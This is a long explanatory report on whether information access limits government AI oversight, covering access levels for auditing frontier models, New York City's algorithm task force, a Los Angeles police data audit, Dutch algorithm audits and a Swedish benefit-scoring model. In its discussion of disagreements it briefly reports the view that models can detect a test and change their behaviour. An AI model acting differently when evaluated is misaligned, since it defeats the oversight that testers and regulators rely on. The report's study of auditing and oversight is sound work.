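# Information access as the binding constraint on government AI oversight bodies

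## What oversight bodies need to see, and how to tell whether access is the limit

Government AI oversight bodies examine AI systems and the agencies and companies behind them, then report or act on what they find. Some of these systems are automated decision systems, software that makes or helps to make decisions about people for a public agency. Others are the models of frontier developers, the companies that build AI at or near the highest level of capability. The agency that runs the software, the firm that sold it or the laboratory that trained the model almost always holds the evidence, so an oversight body can judge only what these parties let it see or what the law makes them show.

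Access may not be the main thing such bodies lack. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear energy. They attributed the weakness of past AI audits to shortfalls in capacity, competence and access, without separating the three. The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and neither a disclosure law nor new engineers will help an office much unless it ends up with both information and people to read it.

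### The bodies and what they produce

A task force is a temporary group, typically of officials and outside experts, that makes recommendations. Inspectors general are watchdogs attached to a government or a department, and courts of audit check how a state spends its money. Both produce audit findings, such as a finding that an agency bought a scoring program and never tested it. A regulator enforces rules through orders, fines or bans on selling a product.

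AI safety institutes produce test results. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes them as state-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced systems before or alongside their release. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its newer name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

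How much access an oversight body needs depends on what it has to produce. A task force can recommend that a city publish a list of its algorithms without having seen one run, but a regulator has to prove a breach to impose a fine. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's three-part definition of accountability. Access supplies only the first part, information, which lets outsiders observe the conduct in question. A competent body must also be able to require those responsible to justify that conduct (debate) and to impose consequences (judgment).

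Rost's simplest case is COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its vendor keeps the method as a trade secret, though any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if it were disclosed. But no structured forum exists in which the vendor or the courts must answer for the program's errors, and disclosure would not create one.

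### What there is to see

An oversight body could ask for seven kinds of material about, for example, a program that scores benefit claims for fraud risk or a chatbot from a frontier developer. They are ordered here roughly from least to most revealing.

| Material | What the body receives | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| List of systems | Names, owners and purposes of the software in use | Which agencies score people by computer? |
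| Documentation | Manuals, contracts, summaries of tests | Which facts about a claimant are supposed to affect the score? |
| Outcome data | Past decisions and what happened afterwards | Does the program wrongly flag honest claimants in one district more often than in another? |
| Black-box access | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | Does the score change if only the claimant's postcode changes? |
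| Grey-box access | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to words | How close did the chatbot come to giving a dangerous answer that it withheld? |
| White-box access | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal activity | Does the chatbot have a dangerous ability that ordinary questions fail to bring out? |
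| Outside-the-box access | What surrounds the model: training data, source code, logs, internal test results, staff | Did the developer's own tests reveal the problem before release? |

Oversight bodies do not always need the information in the lower rows of the table. Rost cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as others. That type of finding requires scores and outcomes, but not the formula.

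The terms for access to the model itself come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied them to AI and added the term "outside-the-box". Their comparison of techniques shows that outside-the-box access is a separate dimension from access to the model. An auditor with the full weights can search for hidden abilities and still know nothing about the training data, while one with only the developer's files cannot query the model. The amount of outside-the-box information can also vary widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company might open to an auditor, from system logs and records of computing use to board minutes, user complaints, staff interviews and casual conversations with employees.

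Researchers define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class its simpler form as grey-box. They also say black-box access can include seeing the model's written-out reasoning, which Brundage and colleagues class as grey-box. Anyone who reads that a government tester had "grey-box access" should therefore ask what the tester could do.

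The version of the model also matters. Of two testers with black-box access, one may have only the public product with its filters on, where a refusal hides what the model could have done, while the other may have a version that the developer never trained to refuse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes black-box access the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. The paper adds that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which partly explains why owners resist it.

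Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, had a week or less. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information.

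### How a body gets access

Compulsory power is a legal right to demand documents, data, testimony or access to a model, backed by a penalty. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer gives access that no law requires and may withdraw it. A secure-access arrangement uses controls such as a supervised reading room or a restricted remote connection to let an outsider examine a system without being able to copy or leak it.

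Controls like these can accompany a legal demand as easily as an agreement. Compulsory power also varies in strength. In the United States, according to Stein and colleagues, the public bodies overseeing aviation and medical devices get information on demand, while those overseeing company accounts and the cybersecurity of the power grid get it if they suspect a problem. A drawback of voluntary terms is that outsiders may never see them. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not release it to the public.

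### What "binding constraint" means

The term comes from the economics of growth. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, were arguing against the habit of handing poor countries a long list of reforms and urging them to do as many as possible. Their model starts from distortions, each of which opens a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. If τⱼ is the size of distortion j, and u is the welfare of the average person, then

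du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here λⱼ is the direct gain from making distortion j slightly smaller. The sum is the total of the side effects, because changing one distortion also shifts the gap between social value (μˢ) and private value (μᵖ) in every other distorted activity. These side effects can shrink the gain or turn it into a loss, and nobody can work them all out in advance. Hausmann and colleagues therefore advise reformers to look for the most binding constraint, the distortion with the largest λ, because its direct gain is likely to outweigh the side effects.

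An oversight body may be limited by its information access, skill, authority, independence or resources. The binding constraint is the limit whose removal would most improve oversight if the others stayed the same.

Suppose a city has ten automated decision systems and an oversight office with one analyst, who can examine two systems a year. The city has given the office decision records for four systems, and the office produces two findings a year. If the city opens the records of all ten, the office still produces two findings, because its analyst can't examine any more systems. Suppose instead that the city keeps the other six sets of records closed and the office hires two more analysts. The office can now examine six systems but has records for only four, so it produces four findings. Access is now the limit, and opening the other records would raise the output to six.

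Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings and slow growth in the years that Hausmann and colleagues studied, but the shortage of savings was a binding constraint only in Brazil. Brazil borrowed heavily abroad, and in 1998 its real overnight interest rate was above 30 percent, as expected in a country short of savings. El Salvador's banks had more money than local borrowers wanted and lent to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadoran emigrants sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment hardly changed.

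The useful clue was how hard each country tried to get more of what it lacked. An oversight body makes a similar effort when it goes to court for records, sends staff to read files on site or reconstructs a system from the outside. A body that leaves the data it already holds unexamined is not making that effort.

The binding constraint can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed the weakness of its institutions. The inputs to oversight also depend on each other more than the example of the ten systems suggests. Stein and colleagues observe that public bodies in aviation, health care and several other fields built their expertise through continued access to information, so access that looks useless this year may produce skill later. Comparing mature regimes does not show whether access or staff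 matters more, because those with more access also tend to have more staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that aviation has about 1,800 public auditing staff and medical devices about 1,200, both with information on demand, while the bodies for securities and telecommunications devices have 30 or fewer staff and limited access.

*Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, a later work in the same tradition by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, reports from more than a decade of practice that a finance constraint is often harder to disprove than to prove. All production uses finance, so people readily blame it when production disappoints. The same caution applies to access, because all oversight uses evidence and an office that has achieved little can nearly always name a document it never got. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, makes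 a related point about schooling, which expanded greatly in many developing countries without raising average incomes as expected. It insists that an input can be judged binding only relative to the other inputs.

### Three questions for any case

To tell whether access was the limit in a given inquiry, one has to ask:

1. What did the body ask for?
2. What did it get?
3. Would the rest have changed its finding, or what was done about it?

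The request comes first because a body that never asked for access cannot simply blame a refusal. If it didn't ask, staff may have known they would be refused, or they may have lacked the skill to know what to request, which would point to a different constraint. What the body got includes the level of access, the version of the system, the time allowed and any limits on publication.

The last question is the hardest because it is about something that did not happen. Sometimes a court or a journalist later obtains the missing material, and it overturns or confirms the original finding. Otherwise, one can compare the body with a similar one that had fuller access, or check how much the body used the material it had. The question has two halves because a better finding may not lead to a different outcome. If an agency is free to ignore its auditor, the binding constraint is authority, and more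 data will only improve the report.

Specialists disagree about whether access is usually the limit. Stein and colleagues hold that governments should mandate access, and *Signals in the Noise* lists the inability to compel it among the structural limits of safety institutes. Yet the same paper credits trust between the UK institute and developers with a level of access that no other independent body has achieved, which supports the view that agreements secure deeper access than law does. Others consider skill, authority or independence more important. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether the EU's AI Office has the expertise to govern AI agents, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades oversight bodies on mandate, independence, legal authority, funding and expertise. Rost thinks disclosure becomes less useful once models can detect a test and change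 their behaviour. Developers also have reasons to limit access, chiefly security and the demands on their staff. Charnock and colleagues take these concerns seriously but consider them manageable.

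## The record of New York City's algorithm task force

Members of New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which worked from May 2018 to November 2019, asked the city for a list of the systems it was using and never got one. Such a list is the least revealing thing an oversight body can ask for. The dispute was largely public, so readers can trace the requests and refusals almost month by month through testimony, letters and two competing reports.

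### How a disclosure bill became a task force

James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced the original bill on 24 August 2017. He had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the results that city software produced. His bill required any agency that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or guide policing to publish the source code and let the public inspect and test it. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) gives the fullest history of the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, published this "shadow report" with a coalition of civil rights organisations as a counterpart to the official account.

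At a hearing that October, city officials doubted that the bill was workable. They also feared that it would expose the city's computers to attack and help people game the programs. Technology companies argued that the bill might force them to disclose proprietary information, according to InfoQ (2018). Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, adds that the administration worried about breaching its vendor contracts.

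A second draft dropped the source code requirement. It would have created a task force and required the mayor to publish the name and purpose of every automated decision system in use, along with either a plan for releasing technical information about each system or a detailed statement of why the city could not. The version of 7 December 2017 kept only the task force, so it did not require the city to give reasons for withholding information. The council passed it 47–0 four days later, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

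Local Law 49 asked the task force for recommendations on six matters:

- which systems should come under review;
- how a person could get an explanation of a decision;
- how the city could find out whether a system fell harder on a protected group;
- what to do for people harmed in that way;
- what information to publish;
- whether archiving old systems was feasible.

The law that created the task force gave members no power to demand documents, data or testimony. Its sixth paragraph provided that nothing in the law "shall require compliance with the task force's recommendations or disclosure of any information" if that would break another law, interfere with police work, endanger public health or safety, or "result in the disclosure of proprietary information". A separate clause let the mayor or the chair keep members out of meetings where such information might come up.

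### What members asked for in 2018 and 2019

Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the task force in May 2018. The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) lists 17 members and three chairs, all volunteers. Eleven came from outside government, including computer scientists and civil rights lawyers. The other nine worked for the city, six of them representing agencies such as the police, the Department of Education and the child welfare service. The task force therefore included some of the people best placed to describe the city's systems.

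The task force first tried to agree on which systems Local Law 49 covered, and never did. The law defined them as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or help to make them. Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet that adds up a column of figures. Some members wanted to keep the wording broad so that it included every important system. Others thought broad wording would overwhelm the city with trivial cases and make any recommendation impossible to carry out.

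A coalition of researchers and advocates proposed a way around this in an August 2018 letter, reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). They offered a broad definition but would have let agencies leave out minor tools, such as short-lived Excel formulas, if the agencies published what they had excluded and why.

While the definition was under debate, the outside members kept asking to see actual systems. They also helped design "ADS Cards", forms on which a system's developer or operator would give specific details about it. Two members, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), reported in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* that the city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons they never learned.

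On 26 March 2019 the city comptroller, New York's elected financial watchdog, wrote to the task force's chairs with concerns about agencies' algorithms and asked for information about eight types of system. On 3 April, the day before a council hearing on its progress, the city told task force members that it might provide two examples later.

Jeff Thamkittikasem, the task force's chair and director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, testified at the hearing that the group was "not going to produce a list of algorithms in use by the city". The chairs conceded that it had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any New York system. Stoyanovich and Barocas told the council that members had received no information about the city's systems despite many requests, and that a report built on hypothetical examples would be "abstract and inapplicable in practice". They asked the council to press the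 city and, if that failed, to amend the law to give members legal authority to request information. The text of Local Law 49 printed in the final report seven months later contained no such amendment.

Peter Koo, who had taken over as chair of the technology committee, sent Thamkittikasem 13 sets of follow-up questions on 26 April. He noted that Thamkittikasem had testified to taking no action to obtain examples, but had since told a reporter that two were coming from the transportation and education departments. Koo asked to what extent the task force had considered examining systems at the six agencies whose officials sat on it. He also asked whether it had considered the methods the mayor's data office used to protect people's identities.

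Outside groups meanwhile gathered what information they could. On 11 April the AI Now Institute published a chart of systems known to be in use in the city, drawn from press reports and public documents. In May the Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants, named several scoring tools used in the criminal and juvenile courts. It offered the task force its own analysis of one that helps decide who is eligible for supervised release before trial, and objected that the tool strongly penalised people for their age. The task force's final report contains no assessment of that tool or any other.

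### Two accounts of the same work

The task force reported on 19 November 2019. In a passage on privacy and security, it said that it had developed a procedure for legal review, obtained approvals and reviewed four examples, one each from the city's transportation, police, education and fire departments. It did not name the four systems or draw any findings from them. It also did not describe what members saw, so readers cannot tell whether they read a manual, watched a demonstration or tested the software.

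The task force's recommendations are general. It recommended that the city set up a central office to guide agencies, rank systems by priority, educate the public and develop a way to test for disproportionate impact. It also recommended that agencies report on their highest-priority systems where law and security allow. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, a city spokesperson cited the four reviews and described an overwhelming consensus on "key, actionable recommendations".

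Critics thought the effort had failed. Greyerbiehl, writing for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, argued that the report offered broad ideas that did not require a task force. The group's director, Albert Fox Cahn, had taken part in the task force in 2018. Cahn and O’Sullivan (2019) testified that members had pushed throughout to learn about the city's existing systems and that the mayor's office had refused to tell them.

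Some of this criticism is stronger than the rest. Richardson's coalition wrote the shadow report in anticipation of the official one, without reviewing it, so the shadow report's evidence about access comes mostly from the spring of 2019 or earlier. Meredith Whittaker, a dissenting member, co-founded the institute that published the shadow report. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, a city spokesman replied that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and events and had misunderstood the task force's legal mandate. The testimony of Stoyanovich and Barocas is harder to discount because both were sitting members and the chairs admitted the central fact at the same hearing.

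The two accounts are mostly compatible on what happened. Members had seen no systems by April 2019 and four by November. The accounts differ on whether four were enough and on why the recommendations were so general. The task force's explanation was the need for consensus. Some members had wanted agencies to report highly detailed information about each system, including its rationale, technical features and evaluations. Some had wanted the new central office to have enforcement powers. Others disagreed, and the report kept only what everyone could accept. Members had thus drawn up specific proposals without having seen the systems, but could not agree on them. A complete inventory of systems would not have settled those arguments, although real examples might have strengthened one side.

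### The city's reasons for holding back

The city had a fair argument about the task force's mandate. Local Law 49 called for recommendations on procedures, and Koo went beyond its text when he wrote that it required the task force to review systems for disproportionate impact. But the task force described its own job as examining how the city used such systems before making recommendations. Richardson also points out that when the council removed the compulsory list from the bill, no city official said that listing systems would be outside the task force's mandate.

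The city showed task force members nothing during most of the first year. The breadth of the definition was a good reason not to promise a complete list of automated decision systems, but the city could still have shown members clear examples. A program that matches pupils to high schools, for instance, is an automated decision system under every definition discussed.

Privacy and security are stronger reasons not to publish information than not to show it to appointed members. The task force held its working meetings in private, and the law already allowed the chair to restrict attendance when sensitive material came up. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but they objected to the city using privacy and security as blanket reasons to withhold information. They argued that members could weigh such concerns only if they knew the basic facts about a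 system and the specific risk of revealing them.

Vendors' rights are more difficult, because a city cannot simply ignore a confidentiality clause it has signed. One task force member worked for Microsoft's research arm and another ran a trade group for the city's technology companies, so a vendor might reasonably have wanted limits on what members saw. This concern applies much more to source code and design documents than to a system's name and purpose. Richardson told Nextgov that in future contracts New York should use its purchasing power and buy only from firms willing to disclose how their technology works.

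The four reviews suggest that these obstacles could be overcome case by case. Other places also did some of what New York did not. Vermont created a statewide task force on artificial intelligence five months after New York's. By April 2019, according to Cahn and O'Sullivan, Vermont's task force had heard experts at publicly broadcast hearings and was posting its agendas and minutes, while New York's had not yet held a public forum. However, they were comparing openness to the public and did not report whether Vermont's members had examined any state system.

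Seattle is a closer comparison for the list itself. Nextgov reported that the city updated a list of surveillance technologies every quarter and included some other systems its agencies used. Portland, Oregon, had resolved to evaluate the effects of automated decision systems but had not inventoried them. Seattle's example suggests that a city can start with a narrower category of technology and add to it without first agreeing on what counts as an automated decision system.

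### The inventory since 2019

On the day the report came out, de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer by executive order. Greyerbiehl doubted that the officer would ever get a comprehensive list, since the order left the post's powers unclear and the city had not set aside a budget. A week later, Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report their systems every year. Annual reporting has since become a legal duty, and the city now publishes its list under Local Law 35. Mayor Eric Adams discontinued the officer's post in 2022 when he set up a central Office of Technology and Innovation, according to City & State (2023).

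The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then audited the city's governance of AI between January 2019 and November 2022. His staff looked at the police and the departments of education, child welfare and buildings, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Smart Cities Dive reported that agencies had to declare certain uses of AI each year but had no rules or guidance on how to use it.

One finding shows that a reporting law cannot make an agency list AI tools it does not know about. Buildings over six storeys in New York must have their facades inspected every five years. The Department of Buildings let inspectors use AI tools to spot defects, alongside any hands-on inspection required, but according to The Forum, a local newspaper, it did not make them report whether they had done so. City Hall responded that much of the audit concerned the previous administration and that the new technology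 office would bring a more coordinated approach.

DiNapoli's office reported in a follow-up on 27 August 2026 that, as of April, the city had only partially implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations. The city had written guidance on generative AI, formed a steering committee and begun to assess risks. It still had no complete inventory, no formal process for public complaints and no agreed definition of AI, eight years after the task force first took up a similar question. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) pointed out that the arrangements were voluntary, with agencies reporting their own tools and some risk assessments optional.

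The technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is consistent with the audit, because a longer list may reflect better reporting or just more software, and a central office that relies on agencies' declarations cannot count the tools they leave out. Laws that the council passed in 2025 also require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. City Hall told City & State that summer that the budget included six positions for the office, but had made no further announcement about its work.

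### Was access the limit?

Members asked for far less than an audit would require. They wanted a list of existing systems and enough detail about some of them to make useful recommendations. For most of the first year they got nothing, and by the end they had reviewed four examples, in unknown detail, and still had no list. Documents from both sides support these answers to the first two questions, about what the body requested and what it received. This kind of evidence is strong on requests and refusals because the people who made them testified publicly.

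The record is much weaker on the third question, whether the missing material would have changed the findings or what the city did about them. The documents do not show whether any of the unseen programs was inaccurate or unfair, and no one later obtained the same material and compared it with the report.

The state audit is the closest comparison. DiNapoli's staff examined practices inside four agencies, three of which had officials on the task force, and made specific findings, such as the gap in facade inspections. But they were also professional auditors working for an official outside city government, so their better results cannot be credited to access alone.

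The task force's main shortage was probably not skill, since its members included leading researchers on algorithmic fairness. They also made the kind of effort that Hausmann and colleagues would look for when searching for a binding constraint. They designed forms to collect the information, asked for it repeatedly and went to the council when the city refused. Access to information was very likely the binding constraint on the narrower job of describing and judging the city's systems.

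Independence and authority look at least as important as access to information for the larger aim of changing how agencies behaved. The mayor appointed the members, his office ran the meetings and was to draft the report, and nobody had to follow the recommendations. Later evidence also suggests this. The city now collects far more information about its algorithms than the task force saw, yet in April 2026 it still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

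The task force had 18 months, so a legal right to information might not have helped it either, unless that right produced records quickly. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, used New York's freedom of information law to ask the police for records on software that predicts where crime will occur. Its testimony in the AI Now Institute compilation says that the police refused, and that it appealed unsuccessfully and then sued. A little over a year after it sued, the court ordered the release of many of the records, and the police took almost another year to produce some of them.

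## Audits by inspectors general and courts of audit

New York's task force could only request information. Inspectors general and courts of audit usually have a statutory right of access, which obliges the agency under audit to open its records and let its staff answer questions. If refusals are the main limit on oversight, these auditors should learn much more than the task force did. Audits in Los Angeles, New York, the Netherlands and Sweden suggest that they do, and that the agencies themselves lack much of the information the auditors still cannot get.

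### How far a right of access reaches

The US Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles federal inspectors general to the records available to the agency they oversee and lets them subpoena documents from outside parties. The right to agency records covers only what the agency itself has. An agency that rents a scoring program may have the contract, the manual and the scores, while the vendor keeps the code and the test results. The inspector general can subpoena those, but the vendor may fight the subpoena in court. State, city and foreign auditors work under other laws, and some cannot compel a private company to produce documents.

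An auditor who fails to get a piece of information has usually met one of three obstacles:

- access refused: the agency has the information and will not hand it over;
- information held by a contractor: a supplier has it, and the agency may never have seen it;
- information never collected: nobody recorded it, or nobody kept the record.

An enforceable right of access deals with refusals only if the agency answers truthfully, and some agencies have not. When a contractor holds the information, auditors need either the power to demand it from the contractor or a contract that gives the agency the material from the start. If nobody collected the information, only a duty to keep records will help, and only for the period after the duty takes effect.

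### Records that nobody kept

On 14 August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the city's police, directed its inspector general, Mark Smith, to review three data programs. His office published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in 2019.

One of the programs, PredPol, is commercial software that used ten years of crime data to mark small boxes on a map where thefts of or from vehicles were likely in the next 12 hours. Another, Operation LASER, picked out both zones with a lot of gun crime and individual people. Analysts in each police area gave a person five points for belonging to a gang, for example, and one for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. The 12 people with the most points went on a list of "Chronic Offenders". The third program, ELUCD, surveyed residents through advertisements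 on their phones.

Smith's staff got nearly everything the department had on the two policing programs. They gained access to each database, interviewed personnel in eight police areas and found the department "very open and receptive". When they asked for any documents that explained the programs, the department supplied two on how to select and follow up Chronic Offenders. These left it unclear who counted as a gang member or what made a police contact a "quality" one.

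The database of Chronic Offenders held 637 people, 234 of them marked as active. Police staff marked people as active with a checkbox that recorded no dates, so the auditors had difficulty working out how long anyone had been on the list. The entry form had no field for race, so the auditors looked up each active person's race themselves. About 53 percent were Latino and 31 percent Black, roughly the same shares as among people arrested for violent crime. The auditors also classified some 2,250 notes of police activity, but for about half they could not tell whether LASER had prompted the activity.

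The program called for a bulletin on each listed person, for officers to read at roll call. The auditors picked 101 active cases with especially high or low scores and received no bulletin for 42 of them. Two of the eight areas they visited had never made bulletins, and the department had no rule about keeping them, so the missing bulletins were not necessarily withheld.

The patrol data had other faults. Officers' cars logged 138,498 hours in LASER zones during 2018, but about half of that time was logged by unoccupied parked cars. Three zones contained police premises, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the total. The department's two systems for tracking PredPol patrols gave conflicting figures. In the Devonshire area, one showed 3,877 hours of patrols at predicted locations in 2018 and the other showed 901. In the Harbor area, the figures were 9 and 373. One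 system relied on officers to log in and out, while the other tracked their cars automatically. The auditors decided not to analyse changes in PredPol patrols and crime by area or by quarter.

The auditors named "a lack of clear, reliable data" as the most significant barrier to evaluating the Chronic Offender Program. No legal power would have removed this barrier, because the department could not hand over dates and reasons that its staff had never entered. The auditors recommended that the database record why and when each person was added and what officers did as a result.

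Some of the audit's strongest findings came from the visits. Five of the eight areas had taken names from informal referrals and two did not use the point system at all. In the whole database, 112 people had a score of zero. An auditor with only the scoring formula would have missed that officers often ignored it.

The gaps in the data did not prevent change either. The department had suspended the Chronic Offender Program in August 2018, and Courthouse News reported that the department would stop collecting information on the people it deemed most likely to commit crimes. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that police leaders announced changes to PredPol in October 2019, seven months after the inspector general had been unable to determine whether it reduced crime. These changes cannot be credited to the audit alone, since community groups had already brought their objections to the board.

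New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in June 2020, requires the police to publish an "impact and use policy" for the surveillance technologies they use. The inspector general for the police, who is part of the city's Department of Investigation, must audit those policies every year. The first report was the department's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). In May 2024 the department released a second, on the policies for five technologies introduced in 2023, including a remotely operated robot called Digidog. That December it announced a third, on drones.

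The main dispute has been over which tools need a policy. The police maintained that many new tools were "enhancements" of technologies that existing policies already covered. City & State reported that they kept this position after the 2022 audit criticised it, although they published a separate draft policy when the mayor announced a trial of gun-detection scanners in the subway. When the police wrote no separate policy for a tool, the auditor had none to examine. A stronger right to documents would not change that, but a tighter legal definition of a new technology might.

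These reports are weaker evidence about access to AI than the Los Angeles review because the law requires an audit of the written policy. A policy on facial recognition can be complete and accurate even if the software misidentifies people. The NYC Department of Investigation counted 21 of the 24 recommendations that the inspector general made in 2024, across all its work, as accepted, but the inspector general was still working with the police to carry them out.

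### What companies and other bodies hold

The Los Angeles auditors' clearest example of the contractor problem was ELUCD, a company that ran its surveys at its own expense and had no contract with the police. The police had asked for $500,000 to pay for the service but were turned down. ELUCD gave the auditors a sample weekly report based on about 20,000 surveys, but the police did not have the underlying data. Without it, the auditors "did not examine this program further". A right to police records would not have helped, because the auditors needed the power to demand data from a private company. It would have been odd to use that power on a firm that the city was not paying.

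Auditors can sometimes get information on a vendor's system easily. For PredPol, they downloaded patrol data for January 2019 from the company's site and found 24,247 visits to 1,359 predicted locations. About 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute, which suggests that officers were mostly driving past. The most visited location, with 458 visits, contained a police building.

They do not report asking for PredPol's formula. They cited published research on how well the software predicted crime, including an experiment in which crime was almost twice as likely at places the software chose as at places human analysts chose. The formula might have shown why the software favoured some neighbourhoods, but determining whether the patrols worked required knowing where officers went and what they did there.

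Other public bodies can also hold the missing information. The New York inspector general's first report covers some tools that the police use but do not own, such as licence plate readers run by the city's transportation department and cameras in the subway. The Department of Investigation oversees the transportation department but not the state authority that owns the subway cameras.

The Netherlands Court of Audit was aware of the problem before it audited any individual algorithm in depth. In a November 2021 presentation, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) listed data and algorithms owned by outside suppliers among the threats that algorithms bring to government, and recorded auditors' worry that algorithms were "black boxes". The court's first study of the subject, *Understanding algorithms*, concluded more optimistically that an algorithm "does not have to be a black box", though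 auditors need specific tools to examine one.

At that point, the lack of a standard limited the Netherlands Court of Audit more than the lack of access did. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so nobody had a basis for checking a system. The Court wrote an assessment framework in 2021 after consulting many government organisations. It applied the framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), using a risk analysis to select nine systems at different organisations. Some were simple aids, such as a program that sends traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated decisions, such as those on housing benefit.

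The Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of the nine government algorithms it audited did not meet basic requirements, according to its summary, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off carries risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, civil servants had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

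The Court was able to pass or fail each of the nine systems, so whatever access it had was enough for that purpose. The same access might not support a harder judgment. Documents and interviews can largely show whether an agency has controls over its algorithm, but an auditor needs data on outcomes to find out how often the algorithm is wrong, and about whom.

### Data that a Swedish agency refused to journalists

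Sweden's Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF) did get such data. It oversees the Social Insurance Agency, which has used machine learning since 2013 to score benefit applicants. A high enough score triggers an investigation. ISF's director-general said at a seminar that the inspectorate had 51 employees and could neither impose sanctions nor issue binding rules, according to the insurer Afa Försäkring's account of the event, *ISF värnar en rättssäker och effektiv socialförsäkring*.

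In 2018 ISF reported on the model that scored claims for temporary parental allowance, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child. ISF had data on 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, and the result of each investigation. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. ISF concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected the conclusion and questioned ISF's method.

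In October 2021 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports began asking the agency about its algorithms under Sweden's freedom of information law. Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes three years of refusals and two trips to court. As a test, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, and the agency told them the figures were confidential. Its general argument was that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection.

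The reporters then asked ISF for the data behind the 2018 study, and ISF released the dataset that the agency had refused to give them. Amnesty International USA noted that this was possible only because the inspectorate had requested the data earlier. An auditor's right of access can therefore benefit people who lack that right, if the auditor keeps the data and is willing to share it.

With the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, Lighthouse Reports tested the data against six definitions of fairness. One of them compares how often the model wrongly flags innocent people in different groups:

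false positive rate of a group = people in the group wrongly flagged ÷ all people in the group who made no mistake

The numerator of this fraction comes from the cases the model selected. The random sample of 1,047 cases makes it possible to estimate the denominator, because it shows how often each group makes mistakes when nobody has singled it out. Without that sample, the reporters could have counted the people the model wrongly flagged, but not compared them with the innocent people it left alone.

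Among people who had made no mistake, the model was more than 1.7 times as likely to flag women as men. The ratio was 2.4 for people with a foreign background and more than 3 for people without a university degree. But by another measure, the people flagged with a foreign background had made a mistake 1.2 times as often as those flagged with a Swedish background. An agency that cares mainly about finding errors can cite this result, while a critic can cite the unequal rates of wrongful flagging.

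The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of the people flagged is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse applied the test to the 2017 data and found that the agency could have kept using the model unchanged. The agency and its inspectorate had the same data but disagreed about what counted as equal treatment, so more access would not have settled their dispute.

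The agency withheld from the reporters the code, the list of inputs and its more recent fairness evaluations. The data came in five versions, each split by a single characteristic, so nobody could use it to check whether immigrant women fared worse than immigrants or women in general. The reporters could show that the model treated groups unequally but not which inputs caused it.

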